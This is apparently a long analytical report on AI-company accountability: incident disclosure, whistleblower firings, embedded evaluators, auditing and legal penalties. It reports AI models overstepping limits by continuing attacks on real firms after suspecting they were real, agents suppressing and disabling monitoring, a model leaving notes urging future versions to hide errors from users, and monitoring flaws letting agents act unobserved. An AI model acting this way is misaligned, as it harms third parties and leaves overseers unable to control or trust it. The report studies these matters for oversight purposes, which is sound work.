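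Prompt disclosure is even weaker evidence of how safe a company's models are. By Google's account, its model ended each intrusion once it had identified the systems as real, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after inferring that they might be, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google was slower to disclose but may have had the better-behaved model, though this relies on Google's own account.

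Google said it had stayed silent because nobody had suffered harm, and it compared the episode to a "bug bounty", a scheme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. A threshold of this kind has some merit, since publishing every trivial fault would make the serious ones harder to notice. But a near miss can reveal the same danger as a disaster, as the United crew's did in 1974. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, objected that the models were exceeding their limits and carrying out real attacks, regardless of the damage. Google also decides for itself whether there was any harm.

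OpenAI had used similar reasoning before. In April 2023 its leaders told staff and the board that a hacker had broken in, but they didn't tell the public because the intruder hadn't reached customers' or partners' data. They didn't inform the FBI either, because they saw no threat to national security. The breach became public only in July 2024, as Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) recounts. Some employees had worried that China might be trying to steal the company's technology, so they were evidently less sure than its leaders that there was no threat.

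### Finding more by looking harder

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. If Anthropic had checked a random 1,000 of its 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 98% chance of missing all three cases, and could then have truthfully said that a review found nothing. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and raised its total to four (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). It is somewhat reassuring that a much wider search added only one case. But a report of no incidents means little unless the company also says how many records it checked and what it was looking for.

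OpenAI's total grew much more. Its first statement described one attack. A week later it said the models had also broken into four accounts on other services during that attack, and a few more in other tests. In mid-September it published six more examples of misbehaviour and a framework for reporting future cases. By November, California's attorney general had alleged at least 80 cyber incidents in a lawsuit that no court has yet decided, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

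The two totals count different things, and OpenAI faced intense outside scrutiny, so the totals alone don't show that OpenAI is 20 times as dangerous as Anthropic. OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem every major AI company has found. But the growing total shows how little outsiders could have inferred from the first announcement.

The amount of detail in a disclosure matters too. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's long account of the attack with OpenAI's short one. OpenAI later published a 37-page report, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages of their own. However, OpenAI had asked the nonprofits to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).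 Their findings therefore can't show whether the same thing happened in June.

Some incidents may never reach even the company's own records, and an honest company will still under-report if its software can hide them. In October OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

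### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, but outsiders can't see when a company shortens a safety test or ignores a researcher's objection. Employees may be the only people who can say what happened.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned, which were often worth more than everything else they owned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. This made it much more misleading than an ordinary confidentiality clause, because outsiders who don't know that former employees can't speak may take their silence for contentment.

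Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, said he had given up his shares so that he could criticise OpenAI. He had left because he'd lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. If people had to risk a fortune to voice such concerns, those who shared them but stayed silent probably outnumbered the few who spoke.

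OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to cancel former employees' shares, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. Within days of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their shares, and released them from their promise not to criticize the company unless the company had made the same promise to them. The withdrawal was an improvement, but it came only after a journalist exposed the agreements, so it is better evidence that publicity works than that OpenAI would have changed the terms on its own.

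Current employees also had difficulty reporting concerns. After the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, an investigation concluded that his conduct didn't require his removal. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with their boards, regulators and an independent organisation.

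### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had argued for keeping AI systems' reasoning visible to people. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read them to find out why a model misbehaved. Balesni had proposed that companies agree not to adopt designs that would hide this reasoning. He shared a version of his proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission and had removed the company's secrets.

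On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for a leak. Its investigators suspected Greenblatt of being the source, asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him. A week later OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

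OpenAI says its investigation found that the employees it fired had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. It says their use of a messaging app it hadn't approved was one reason for the firings, but not the only one. The company hasn't said publicly what information they mishandled.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation for their firing. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI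 safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

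The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks the reasons OpenAI gave for firing three people at once were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person. That is suspicious, but one leak investigation could find different violations by different people. There is also some evidence for OpenAI's account. On 10 September Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and the next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he could say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. If the company had only wanted to punish public criticism, it could have acted then. But the researchers think OpenAI objected more specifically to their work with outsiders and their opposition to designs that would be harder to monitor.

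OpenAI may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, and any company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks them. But it could have given each researcher a written explanation, or let an independent lawyer examine the evidence and say whether it supported the dismissals. Without either, outsiders can't tell which side is right. In a similar earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had criticised its security, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

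The dismissals could damage the record even if they were justified. Suppose 20 employees know about a serious problem and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 33%. If only three people know, it falls from 49% to 6%. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are safe.

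### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected whistleblowers at frontier AI developers whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Companies may not retaliate or use contracts to prevent such reports. The larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the concern.

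The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not messages to a journalist or a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. The three researchers' warnings to their managers might qualify for protection if they had good reason to think the danger was specific and large enough. If they sued and showed that protected warnings had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A court could then examine evidence that the public hasn't seen.

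From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act. This protection can also cover someone who goes to the press, for example if an earlier report to the authorities led to no action or if the danger is imminent.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors throughout the United States and prevent companies from making them sign away that protection. Another federal proposal could make less information public. According to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to report incidents. After criticism, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law.

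The public may still learn little about any one company from warnings made under California's law, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymizes the reports, so readers will probably learn what worries people in the industry but not which companies they work for.

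## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Employees' warnings reach the public unpredictably, so outsiders who want a steadier view of an AI company need their own representative inside it. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to systems and information the public never sees. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in embedded evaluators. By late November both companies had announced terms that outsiders could compare with the promises.

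### What an outside check needs

Anthropic says that anyone evaluating the most advanced AI models needs expertise, independence, access and the freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Some evaluators in older industries have lacked one of these. The Boeing employees who checked parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA weren't independent, and INPO's expert inspectors don't publish their reports.

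In AI, expertise includes noticing when a test has failed, for example because the model was only pretending to share its developer's aims. Evaluators also need access to information about how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work, as well as to the model itself. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, explains why in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using it internally for a long time, and a model that worked against its developer could already have done serious damage. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and on how its staff respond to warning signs, which nobody can learn from the model alone. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

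Apollo adds that tests of finished models couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted embedded access for itself, so it had an interest in saying this. But OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

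Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to protect an auditor's independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, and people moving between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for the most agreeable auditor. The group also wants alternatives to having the company pay its auditor. It is less strict about publication and would accept giving the public a summary or a redacted report, while the company's directors, and sometimes a regulator, would read the full one.

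### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts on the company's word:

- **AAL-1** was the best that anyone was doing when they published their proposal in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular AI system.
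- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to rely on the company's statements. The audit also looks at risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks.
- **AAL-4** leaves so little on trust that the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, because neither the techniques nor the organisations are ready. They want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund the missing research, and they want the leading companies to try early versions of these audits.

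Only AAL-4 can rule out deception, because at lower levels the auditor relies on statements it can't check, and any of them might be false. An auditor who tests every model on a company's list, for example, still has to trust that the list is complete, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. If a conclusion depends on five unchecked statements, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is nearly 10%. The risk is higher with a company that intends to deceive, because it will lie about things the auditor can't check. Audits at the lower levels can still catch honest mistakes, which are probably more common than fraud.

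### Why good behaviour isn't enough

Even if a company is completely honest, its auditor might be unable to establish what governments want to know. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Most of the available evidence comes from observing the model's behaviour in tests. But a model that successfully hides its aims passes these tests just as a model with nothing to hide does, so by Bayes' rule a pass doesn't change the relative odds of the two.

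Seth and Sankarapu listed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents and examined seven of them closely. For each of the seven, independent evaluators could not get enough access to verify everything the document seems to assume they can. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check, or if the evidence supports only a weaker claim, though a fragile claim may still be true. They also think behavioural tests are good enough for some purposes. If a model helps a tester do something dangerous, the tester doesn't need to look inside it to know that it can.

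Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators looking for hidden objectives to also examine the model's internal activity. One method uses a probe, a simple statistical tool that learns to tell honest answers from deceptive ones by the accompanying activity. In experiments they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That is impressive, but if one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them will still raise about ten false alarms for every real one. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for looking inside models aren't yet good enough to settle on their own whether a model has hidden objectives.

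Their argument is strongest when the model knows that someone is testing it. An embedded evaluator can also read records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, when it has less reason to expect a test. Those records can't prove that the model has no hidden aims either, but it would have to hide such aims for months, rather than an afternoon, to keep them out of the records.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

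METR reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments from outside for about a year before any METR staff worked inside the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. But METR had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and METR's methods wouldn't have been robust against a company that tried to mislead it.

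METR (2026) later reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. METR published its original review, an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and an appendix explaining how the two differ. This is good practice because it lets readers see how the reviewer's judgement changed as the company revised its text.

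METR also tested models directly, including Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for deception, hacking skills and the ability to work independently for long periods, among other things. In all this work, the company being evaluated decided what to give the evaluators, and in the reviews it also wrote the argument METR was judging. An embedded team can look for problems that the company hasn't thought to write about.

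### From pledge to signed terms

In a September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Altman's phrase as "employee-like access". This standard is fairly specific, since anyone who has worked in an office has some idea of what employees can see and whom they can talk to. Neither pledge seems to have come with a deadline.

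The negotiations were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about any limits. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more flexible.

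OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). The table compares the five arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
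| Team size | Six | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Unclear | Unclear |
| Contact with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | Staff OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear | Unclear |
| Excluded material | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Anything beyond agreed models and documents, unless OpenAI grants a request | In the first phase, everything outside one large training run | Unclear |
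| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance; METR can publicly dispute them | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions | Unclear | Unclear |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | One report, with no results on unreleased models | Unclear | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
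| Funding | Unclear | Unclear | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Unclear | Unclear |

### How close Anthropic came

Anthropic has largely kept its promise in less than five weeks. The METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with the team, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. If Anthropic removes something, METR can say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information, which gives the company a reason not to abuse its right to remove material.

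Keeping customer data and legal advice from METR probably doesn't weaken its assessments much. The ban on sharing details of model architecture could matter more, because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been trying to protect that ability to read a model's reasoning. If Anthropic adopted a design that hid more of a model's thinking, METR might notice that less was readable but be unable to examine the design responsible.

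Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish, so its review doesn't meet Anthropic's condition about freedom to publish, though Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights afterwards. The company is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

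### How close OpenAI came

OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise by the end of November. The clearest evidence comes from Transluce, one of its own assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, and many records from earlier training and testing, but it has to ask for anything else.

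Apollo will get relevant code and training data, and will be able to question versions of a model from partway through training. But it can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before talking with them substantively. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages either. She says employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. The approval rule may deter the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from, particularly after the October dismissals, which two of the researchers say were partly about their contact with outside organisations.

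Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers could reasonably treat a refusal as a mildly bad sign, since OpenAI would usually want to confirm good news.

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish what it finds about such models. Its complete report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The publication ban covers the models that the public should worry about most, if Apollo's argument is right. It would apply to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, if Transluce studied that model before any release.

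METR will start with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. However, Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Seth and Sankarapu consider analysis of a model's internals essential for outside verification. OpenAI has given that job to Goodfire, whose findings, unlike the other assessors', are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The work may be useful, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

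OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Its spokeswoman said there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is a reasonable defence of starting small, though Anthropic gave METR much more access a month earlier, when there were no standards either.

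Altman's promise had no clear deadline, so OpenAI can still say that it intends to keep it. But OpenAI's announcement said that the new programme supports a different set of commitments, those under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed the accord in September, and it includes independent assessments of their safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but he notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge and suspects that the company is retreating from it. A company that replaces a strong promise with a weaker one without announcing the change faces few consequences. The next chance to check comes in early 2027, when Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment with broader access.

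The other signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The last four have therefore accepted outside assessment in principle, but none seems to have announced an embedded team by the end of November.

### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But regulators choose those examiners, and the banks can't dismiss them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften the criticism in its first report. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals had already exposed the risks of self-policing.

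The companies do have reason to be careful, because an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival or have them stolen. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and it disclosed in August that attackers in one of them had stolen a key for using publicly available models. OpenAI says it can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are sensible things to check. OpenAI also chose assessors that aren't easily swayed. METR had already helped write an unflattering account of the Hugging Face attack, and Mowshowitz, who criticises the terms, calls all four assessors good picks.

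The evaluators mainly respond by disclosing their limits. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the board's safety committee. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement. Such disclosure stops a company from presenting a narrow review as a broad one, though it doesn't recover the missing evidence.

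OpenAI can redact the evidence behind one of Apollo's conclusions, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Readers would still see the conclusion but would have to take it on Apollo's word. Trusting an evaluator instead of the developer is an improvement if the evaluator has less to gain from being wrong, but it makes the evaluator's own independence and track record much more important. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several joint studies, so readers may want to know how often it has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI.

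### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thinks the METR team will spend most of its time just keeping up with what Anthropic's employees produce, and that large banks get far more examiners. He would still rather have the team than not. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

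Arithmetic supports both of them. Anthropic's search for intrusions covered about 481 million transcripts. Six people who each read one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, every day of the year, would need more than 450 years to read them all. They could find common problems quickly, though. If one transcript in 1,000 shows a certain fault, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including an example, and the team could read that many in little more than a day. But if the four intrusions Anthropic eventually found appeared in one transcript each, the same sample would have had about one chance in 40,000 of including any of them.

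A small team therefore has to use AI to search the records, and this has already caused problems. Three researchers worked inside OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, with only two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should allow people to check much more, but the amount of material will also grow.

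### What embedded evaluators have found

METR and Redwood Research tried a small embedded evaluation at OpenAI before either chief executive made his pledge. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the company-issued devices the researchers used never left the building.

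In three weeks, two people found several weaknesses that OpenAI hadn't known about, some of which could have let agents act without the intended monitoring. This is good evidence for embedding evaluators, because tests of a finished model wouldn't have revealed a fault in the company's own safeguards. OpenAI also deserves some credit for letting critics examine a sensitive system while the Hugging Face attack was damaging its reputation.

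The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary. METR and Redwood weren't allowed to say independently what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce have since obtained the right to explain how redactions affect their findings, so OpenAI's terms have improved in this respect but fall short of Altman's promise.

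OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes when they published. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring, which would give someone outside the company a chance to check them.

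## How law makes a company answerable for what it said

An embedded evaluator who finds that a company has broken a promise can often publish the finding, but can't fine the company or order it to change. A court or regulator may be able to do both if a law gives the promise some legal force. Some laws punish companies for misleading people through any statement they chose to make. Others require a company to publish safety rules and follow them. A company can also sign an agreement with a government, as OpenAI did in October 2025.

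Laws against misleading people have an important gap, because a sincere promise doesn't become a lie when a company breaks it. Suppose a company promises in January to test a model for 30 days, means it, and runs out of time in June. It has broken its promise, but it hasn't lied unless it then tells people that it finished the test.

### Misleading consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Private citizens can't sue under the act, but they can complain to the FTC. *In re OpenAI* (2024), a complaint by the privacy group EPIC, accused OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices and asked the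 FTC to investigate and seek an injunction.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order governing the company's conduct, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking it.

In 2026 the FTC began investigating whether leading AI companies were putting consumers at risk, and an official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's year, the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Companies must comply with such demands, but receiving one doesn't mean they are accused of wrongdoing. The FTC may find promises about catastrophes harder to use than promises about privacy.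 People choosing a chatbot clearly care who reads their messages, but a rule about when its maker stops training is less clearly a reason for them to choose a different one.

### Breaking a published safety framework

California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, deals with broken promises more directly. It applies most strictly to frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the state doesn't have to prove that a company that broke its framework never meant to follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company is following its framework, but excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

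Under SB 53, a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it risky to break a rule secretly, but not to replace it openly with a weaker one.

Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. This is low under the deterrence condition, which requires the expected penalty to exceed the gain. Suppose a company could make $100 million by releasing a model in breach of its own framework, and the attorney general has a 50% chance of discovering and proving one violation. The expected fine is $500,000, which leaves the company an expected gain of $99.5 million. Even if detection were certain, the fine for one violation would deter the company only if the gain were below $1 million. At a 50% chance of detection, the attorney general would need to prove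 more than 200 separate violations to make this release unprofitable.

At Anthropic's recent revenue of about $1.3 billion a week, a model that raised revenue by 10% would earn back a $1 million fine in about 80 minutes. The rest of the penalty has to come from customers, employees or investors who leave when they learn what the company did. SB 53 may be most useful for giving them a reliable official finding.

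New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and the state's attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With a fine of $3 million and a 50% chance of detection, a company would on average profit from any violation worth more than $1.5 million.

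Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which make violations more likely to be detected. Without audits, a developer could break its framework for years without anyone noticing. But even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would not deter a developer that stood to gain $100 million from the violation.

### Fines that grow with the company

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. A company that signs the code agrees to write a safety framework, give it to the European Commission and follow it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the act and show in some other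 way that it does.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies for intentional or negligent breaches, including giving it misleading information. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million. A fine that size would make the $100 million release unprofitable if the chance of detection were above about 17%. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could hurt the company more than the fine.

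These are maximum fines, and a regulator may hesitate to impose one on a company whose products much of Europe uses. Because they are based on the previous year's revenue, they are also small relative to the current revenue of a company that is growing very fast.

### What a company tells investors

A developer that sells shares to the public takes on further legal risks. Buyers can sue if the document it filed to sell the shares contained a false statement that mattered to investors, and they don't have to prove that the company lied. To sue over other statements, such as an essay by the chief executive, they have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused them a loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can bring its own case without proving that anyone lost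 money.

Anthropic now faces this kind of liability in full. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and *OpenAI Report Card* says that ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Sam Altman's business dealings before the listing.

Investors' lawsuits can be large enough to frighten a frontier developer, but they protect only investors. If a company breaks a safety promise and its shares rise because the new model sells well, its shareholders have no loss to sue over, even if the model endangers everyone else. Disclosing a risk also helps protect a company from these lawsuits, whether or not it reduces the risk. Anthropic told investors that its risks included human extinction, so they would struggle to claim that it had hidden the danger.

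The table compares these routes with the two that California has used against OpenAI, its general consumer law and the agreement of October 2025.

| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | FTC | A statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 per violation of it |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A breach of the company's framework, a missing report or a materially false statement | Up to $1 million per violation |
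| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's attorney general | A missing report or a false statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million; withdrawal of a model |
| Investor law | Shareholders and the SEC | A false statement that mattered to investors, and in many cases intent or recklessness | Investors' losses; SEC fines |
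| California's consumer law | Mainly the attorney general | An unlawful or unfair practice, or one likely to deceive the public | Up to $2,500 per violation; court orders |
| OpenAI's agreement | California's attorney general | A breach of its terms | None stated; a court could order compliance |

Ordinary people have fewer options. A plaintiff in Hawaii argues in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI should, among other measures, reinstate its promise to devote 20% of its resources to safety research. The case looks hard to win, because courts generally enforce a promise only for someone who has a contract or who lost something by relying on the promise.

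### OpenAI's agreement with California

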